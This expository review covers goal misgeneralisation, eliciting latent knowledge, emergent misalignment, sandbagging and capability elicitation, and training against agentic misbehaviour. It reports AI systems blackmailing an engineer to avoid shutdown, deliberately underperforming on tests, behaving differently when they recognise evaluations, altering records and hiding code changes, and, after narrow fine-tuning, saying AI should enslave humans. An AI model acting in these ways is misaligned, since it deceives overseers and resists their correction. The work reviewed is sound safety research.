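Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They looked for examples in actual models, and one was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, after asking the user for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

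The ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something before answering". The prompt told the model to give the value once all the variables were known, but that instruction alone did not resolve the ambiguity. Gopher learned this pattern from a prompt, without any change to its weights, so the case is only an analogy to supervised training.

The InstructGPT case is closer to ordinary training but harder to interpret. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training contained few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the data as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model learned the behavior its training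 rewarded. Shah and colleagues therefore list this only as a possible example.

The clearest cases come from agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed the new partner. The agent did far worse than one moving at random, although it could observe its penalties.

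Another agent collected apples in a simple game where shields protected it from monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not do this. The game never rewarded picking up a shield, so the first agent's mistake resembles the confusion between the button and the lamp.

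*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known earlier case in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training levels also prevented this, but developers would have to know in advance which variations matter.

Greater ability does not necessarily make a model aim at its training objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating those results. If the ratings are biased, more accurate predictions make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. It is much less certain how often this happens in practice, since Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

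### What the model knows and what the labeller would say

A related ambiguity arises when people train a model to answer questions. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives a supervised example. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. Developers train a model on the labels, then use it on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

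The model could have learned to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the first kind of model a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator".

The engineer's mistakes determine which of the two fits the data better. Suppose the engineer always misses one type of timing fault, which occurs in 100 of 10,000 pieces of code. A model that reports the truth agrees with 99% of the labels, but a model that predicts the engineer's labels can agree with all of them, so training favours the second. If the engineer instead made 100 mistakes at random, or none, the two would fit equally well.

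Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that always performs as well as possible, as judged by the evaluator, imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an imitator. This second theorem assumes that training doesn't favor any model over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favor some models, as gradient descent did in the door example, so the theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is.

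Some researchers hope to examine a model's internal workings to find out which objective it aims at. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity contains patterns related to truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers the hypothesis that such knowledge can still be read from a model's internal activity when it answers as an untruthful character. If so, developers might find out what a model knows without relying on its answers. But Shah and colleagues warn that selecting models based on tools that read this activity could produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

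*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how reliable each evaluator is, then asking it after training for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model generalising as intended from imperfect evaluators to an ideal one that was absent from training.

### Is a loss function a goal?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner argues that dividing alignment into outer and inner is a mistake because it leads people towards an unnecessarily difficult plan: find an objective that captures what people want, then make the model care only about that objective. He compares a loss function to a chisel, since it shapes the mechanisms in a network and doesn't have to resemble the result.

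Gradient descent supports part of this, because it uses only the slope of the loss on the training examples. If all the doors in those examples are red and nothing else is, "recognise doors" and "recognise red things" give the same slopes, so training produces the same network whichever one the developers intended.

Turner also argues that complete success at inner alignment could be harmful. Suppose developers want diamonds and grade an agent's plans by how many diamonds an expert would expect from them. An agent that pursued high grades would have a reason to look for plans that fool the expert, whereas an agent that valued diamonds would not. Turner is 95% confident that any such grading procedure has weaknesses that a superintelligent agent could exploit. He would rather use training to build decision-making habits that concern diamonds themselves, and he points out that people did not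 get their values by adopting a precise grading procedure.

In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano uses the terms more narrowly, mostly for this two-step strategy, and says that one cannot generally look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner alignment. If so, Turner's criticism applies to the strategy more than to the concepts. Turner says he is not criticising every version of the division, and he likes Hubinger's later idea of a "training story", in which developers describe the model they hope to get and explain why training would produce it rather than another.

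Calling the loss a chisel also leaves open the hardest question, which is what training on a given loss will produce. In the door example, developers would have to know how the units of measurement affect gradient descent. Shah and colleagues likewise say that the idea of goal misgeneralisation is not enough to predict which goal a model will learn, and that predicting this requires a better understanding of how training methods generalise. Turner expects his way of thinking to encourage such research. He and Hubinger agree that a model need not adopt its training objective as a goal, but Hubinger and colleagues see that mainly as a danger, while Turner thinks it is often good.

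### Would curated data solve the problem?

A more optimistic argument from 2025 holds that developers can largely avoid inner misalignment in language models by training them on curated text instead of using reinforcement learning. Developers would tag passages that show harmful behaviour, train the model to predict both text and tags, and have it generate only the untagged kind of text. Because such a model imitates a known distribution rather than searching for whatever a grader scores highest, developers should be able to predict its behaviour from the data.

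Critics raised several objections:

- Some abilities may require reinforcement learning. Nobody can collect examples of a business plan that no one has thought of yet, and companies already use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics.
- Supervised training on answers that people like could teach the same wrong goal as rewarding those answers, such as flattering the user.
- The model may be able to carry out new kinds of plan before it can tell which of them are harmful.
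- An agent built on a well-behaved model may go on learning. It could reinterpret its goals, or adopt new ones as steps towards the old.

The argument's defenders accept that judgments of harm become less reliable in unfamiliar situations. They suggest treating these situations as harmful by default and including many examples of cautious AI systems in the training text. This might help with the third objection, but only if the model recognises unfamiliar situations.

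The argument also assumes that a person can look at training data and predict what a model will learn from it. Experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt this.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comments (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026; first released in February 2025). The model learned the task, writing insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind.

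The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a killer, and it said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The rate also depends on the questions. On a longer list of 48 questions fixed in advance, it was only 6% for GPT-4o, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

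Betley and colleagues compared the result with three other kinds of fine-tuning. One used secure code, one used examples of complying with harmful requests, and one used the same insecure code but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None had a similar effect. The last comparison is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code differed. They suggest that the model generalizes from the perceived intent behind the answers.

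Their second dataset consisted of number sequences, in which a reader might notice little wrong. A model told to be "evil and misaligned" wrote the sequences, and the instructions were then removed from the data. Fine-tuning on these numbers also produced misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that numbers from a misaligned model can pass on misalignment even after researchers remove such numbers.

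Stopping training early does not look like an easy way to prevent misalignment. In an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, skill at the coding task and misalignment developed at different times, but both kept rising as training continued. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a lower training loss usually went with more misalignment on unrelated questions. They varied the schedule of step sizes, hoping to fit the narrow data equally well without the broader misalignment, but found no substantial improvement.

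These results are evidence that lowering the loss on one task can change a model's behaviour on tasks that the loss never measured, but they don't show that the models acquired a harmful goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation.

### Why does the misalignment spread?

One explanation is that the model already contains representations of various characters, and training on the narrow data strengthens a bad one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such representations in GPT-4o by comparing its internal features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which they call a "toxic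 persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web texts about villains and domination. Nadaf found that a set of directions in a Qwen model's internal activity distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

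Nadaf's results give less support to the idea that intent makes the difference. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models fine-tuned on the educational version. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o may therefore not hold for smaller models, such as the 14-billion-parameter model Nadaf used.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation and treat the effect as ordinary generalisation from similar examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal activity. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answers to it became after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model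 and data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the best layer of each network, so the relationship for single questions is probably weaker.

They also rewrote the training data in a different format without changing the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal directions linked to misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical) but unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Nadaf found a strongly shared direction in separately trained models, but those models had all learned from bad advice on medicine, finance or sports. Both sets of results could be right if fine-tuning strengthens a character most in contexts that resemble the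 training data.

Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in a Qwen model, after only 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

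## Can fine-tuning on a test show what a model can do, or make it behave well?

Before releasing a language model, developers may want to know whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. They can ask it to try, but a capable model may still fail because the question was badly worded or because earlier training taught it to refuse. Safety researchers therefore suggest fine-tuning the model on correct examples of the task and testing it again. They reason that this training will bring out the ability if the model has it, so a model that still fails probably lacks it.

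For this reasoning to hold, training must not only improve the score but raise it to roughly the best the model can do. A model that solves 10% of problems before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards has improved, but if it could have solved 70% with a better prompt, the fine-tuned score still greatly understates what it can do.

If a model fails a test after fine-tuning, how strongly that suggests it lacks the ability depends on how reliably training brings out abilities a model already has. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If training brings out an existing ability 95% of the time and never teaches a new one, a failure lowers that chance to 2%. If training brings it out only 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 15%. Success is ambiguous if training can also teach the ability. If training brings out an existing ability 95% of the time but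 also has a 20% chance of teaching it to a model that lacks it, a success raises the chance that the model already had it from 30% to only 67%.

### What each kind of test assumes

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger distinguishes tests of ability, which measure what a model can do, from tests of alignment, which measure what it would do by default. He compares three ways of testing behaviour, each of which relies on a different assumption.

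| Test | What evaluators do | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Give the model the task | The model doesn't change its behaviour when it recognises a test |
| After reinforcement learning | Reward successful attempts, then test | The model sometimes succeeds during training, so there is something to reward |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Train on correct examples, then test on new ones from the same source | Training on the examples changes the model in the usual way |

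Hubinger expects the assumption behind plain tests to fail for advanced models, because a model can notice signs of a test more easily than people can remove them all. He recommends reinforcement learning for tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate. Reinforcement learning can also find methods that no demonstration contains. One reader gave the example of a video game in which a model might never master an expert's technique but could reach the same score by exploiting a bug. Hubinger agreed that in such cases reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations measure different abilities.

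He trusts supervised fine-tuning most. A model that deliberately resisted training could make either kind of fine-tuning test unreliable, but he thinks resisting training on supervised examples would be very hard until models are far more capable than people.

Hubinger does not extend this trust to tests of alignment. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on examples of refusing bribes, and it then refuses a bribe. They have learned that it can refuse, but the training has changed the default behaviour they wanted to measure. Hubinger thinks reliable tests of alignment will have to be based on understanding how a model works inside, and he says nobody yet knows how to measure that understanding.

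### When is a model "capable" of a task?

Carlsmith's hypothesis about checkable tasks covers tasks that people can check but can't perform. In his example, a blue banana appears on a computer's screen only if someone has hacked the computer. People who couldn't hack it could still see the banana and reward a model for making it appear. Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that a capable model already contains the necessary knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. His main doubt is that people won't know what to reward if the model never succeeds. He is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and also states a weaker version limited to tasks that people can perform.

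One reader objected that the hypothesis could be a tautology. Papers often call a model capable of a task if brief fine-tuning gets it to do the task, and by that definition fine-tuning can always get a capable model to do it. Without that definition, it is unclear what would count against the hypothesis. If fine-tuning for $1,000 gives a 50% success rate and fine-tuning for $1 million gives 95%, the more expensive training may have revealed an ability or created one. The reader proposed asking whether the model, acting freely with similar resources, could do better than the best result people can get from it.

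Another reader suggested two budgets. A model would count as capable if some set of at most 1,000 good examples would get it to do the task, even if nobody has those examples. People would count as able to get it to do the task if they could do so with a large budget, such as 1% of the cost of pretraining. The hypothesis could then be false, because people might lack the examples and find no substitute. But checking 1,000 abilities this way would cost ten times as much as pretraining, and cheaper attempts can fail for ordinary reasons.

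### Models with hidden abilities

To test whether fine-tuning reveals abilities, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned each model on demonstrations without the password and compared its score with the score the password would have unlocked.

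A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems, while MMLU, the multiple-choice test, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution is harder to memorise and contains more information than one letter chosen from four, which provides at most two bits.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Models fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

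Even good demonstrations can be unsuitable for a particular model. In one task, models had to explain what was wrong with a program. Fine-tuning on reference explanations left their scores well below the hidden level, probably because the models couldn't imitate those explanations well. Scores came close to that level when the fine-tuning instead used explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

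Recovery often carried over to other problems. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, models did as well in the other areas as if they had seen examples from all of them. Programming demonstrations also helped with mathematics, and mathematics demonstrations helped with programming. Recovery carried over even when each subject had its own password, though on MMLU the results varied by subject.

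Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without demonstrations. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. The method worked worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model produced too few correct answers to learn from. Hubinger's assumption about reinforcement learning describes this condition.

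### Are these abilities unusually easy to recover?

Password-locked models may make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is at showing what a model can do. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, and that further fine-tuning can remove this wrapper in a few steps. A password lock added by fine-tuning could be such a wrapper.

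Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small models that learned to apply simple functions in sequence. Models locked from the start of training did recover, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later. The hidden skills in the main experiments may also have been unusually prominent, because the researchers had trained the models specifically to use them with the password. An ability that a model picked up incidentally from web text might take more examples to bring out.

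Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested fine-tuning in a more realistic setting. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. A second team, which had to identify those two, fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a test and measured the change. This training restored full performance on that test in both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the exercise.

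One of the two models underperformed on a wide range of tests, and its scores on many of them improved after it saw a demonstration from just one. The other underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. A demonstration from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by seven percentage points but did not improve its score on the puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues' results on transfer may therefore not hold when a model hides only one ability.

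Ordinary models also improved, one of them by ten points on a set of graduate-level science questions, which made it hard to tell which models had been holding back. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves. The team also kept whichever version of each model scored best on the test, which tends to exaggerate gains. Even with fine-tuning, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it.

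That may be enough for a safety test, because an evaluator who wants to know the highest score a model can reach doesn't need to know why the score was low before. The same reasoning supports fine-tuning all models before comparing them. But the evidence comes from two underperforming models, both built from the same Llama model and tested on tasks with clear right answers.

### Demonstrations that make a model worse

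Fine-tuning on correct examples can lower a model's score, so a poor result afterwards doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) trained two models on the same 5,000 expert solutions. The seven-billion-parameter model improved from 11.7% to 15.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The three-billion-parameter model got worse on all three tests, falling from 33.1 to 22.5 on the first. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on that test from 33.1 to 39.1.

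Taylor and colleagues note a related problem. Models that write out long chains of reasoning often develop their own way of working, and training them on another model's solutions can disrupt it. The content of the demonstrations also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Llama model learned substantially from reinforcement learning with limited or unreliable feedback only if it had first been fine-tuned on worked reasoning rather than on final answers.

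Human examples are not always the best available either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels worked as well as or better than training with them on several kinds of task. Processing can also make weak examples more useful. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), researchers arranged a weaker model's attempts in a tree, searched it for the best combinations of steps and trained a stronger model on them. The resulting model outperformed the same strong model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

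So a failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if evaluators have tried several sources of demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning. They should also count the score before fine-tuning, since a model has at least the ability it has already shown.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The opposite mistake is to think a model already had an ability that the fine-tuning taught it. One way to avoid this is to measure how much the model had to learn. If it already has 1,000 skills, telling it which one to use takes about ten bits of information. Teaching it the answers to 1,000 unrelated four-choice questions takes 2,000 bits.

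*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalizes this idea by measuring how many bits of useful, general information a model absorbs in training. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It finds that revealing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar score. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for the model to reach a large share of its best performance.

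Another approach limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting between a thousand and tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the pretrained model.

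For safety tests, whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters less if the people who might misuse a model can fine-tune it themselves, because they could obtain the ability either way. It matters more if users can only send prompts, because a skill the model learned during the test wasn't available to them before.

### Using fine-tuning to find a hidden tendency

Hubinger objects that alignment tests based on fine-tuning show what a model can learn to do, not what it tends to do. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, address this by measuring how easily a model learns a behaviour. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of the behaviour while adjusting only a small share of the available parameters, on the theory that a model that already has the tendency needs less change.

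Kane and colleagues tried this on an open model from the Qwen family that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A large automated search had found prompts that caused this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating either 5% of its parameters or all of them. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much false reporting of code as full training did, but no angry outbursts or drug recommendations. With full training, the model learned all three behaviours, and the difference between the one the search had found and the two it hadn't disappeared.

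The method also separated five models with deliberately hidden tendencies, such as flattering the user's faulty reasoning, from matching models without them, which prompting had failed to do. But when the researchers compared behaviours within each model, without the matching models, the method identified only four of the five tendencies. An auditor would also have to guess which behaviour to test for. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

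### Training on a test of good behaviour

Developers can also fine-tune a model on a test of its behaviour to improve that behaviour. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem mainly to a gap in the training data, because almost all of the safety training consisted of conversations with users, while the dilemmas involved an agent using tools.

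The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI behaved well. In another version, the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision. The model that wrote these answers was given extra instructions, which the researchers removed before training. In a third data set, the AI faced no dilemmas itself but gave careful answers to users who asked for advice about their own ethical problems. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

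| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score every time, as the improvement claim predicts, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered other situations. Training on advice, which was unlike the test, gave about the same test score with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did better overall on an older version of those audits than the models trained on similar dilemmas, including the one trained on 85 million tokens. These results therefore support the improvement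 claim more than the best-choice claim.

The advice data worked partly because they were different and partly because of the last step in making them, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The researchers infer that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about admirable AI systems also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

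Anthropic's released models show the same pattern, though less clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. All these results also come from one company testing its own models and methods.

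In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models on different accounts of the values behind a set of preferences about cheese, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of those preferences. When asked about other subjects, such as art and transport, each model followed the account it had been given. The examples alone did not determine which values the models learned, and this ambiguity is behind the problem of inner alignment.

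### When models recognise the test

A lower rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could strengthen this tendency, because a model that behaves well only in similar situations would fit the training examples as well as one that behaves well in general.

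Training on a test could make the test worse at detecting misbehaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas, both in tests and in real use. After training, it misbehaves in 2% of the dilemmas that look like tests to it and still in 20% of the others. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its rate of misbehaviour falls to 3.8% in tests but only to 19.1% in real use.

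Kutasov and colleagues warn of this danger, although they do not measure how often their models recognised a test. They reduced one source of recognition by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its safety training was partly tied to a particular character. Better behaviour on tests that differ from the training is stronger evidence of a real improvement, but a model might recognise those as tests too.

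Anthropic's researchers prefer to keep some tests unlike anything in the training data, so that a better score reflects behaviour the model did not practise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test and related tests under this approach, but Kutasov and colleagues say the result does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested. After such improvements, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code.
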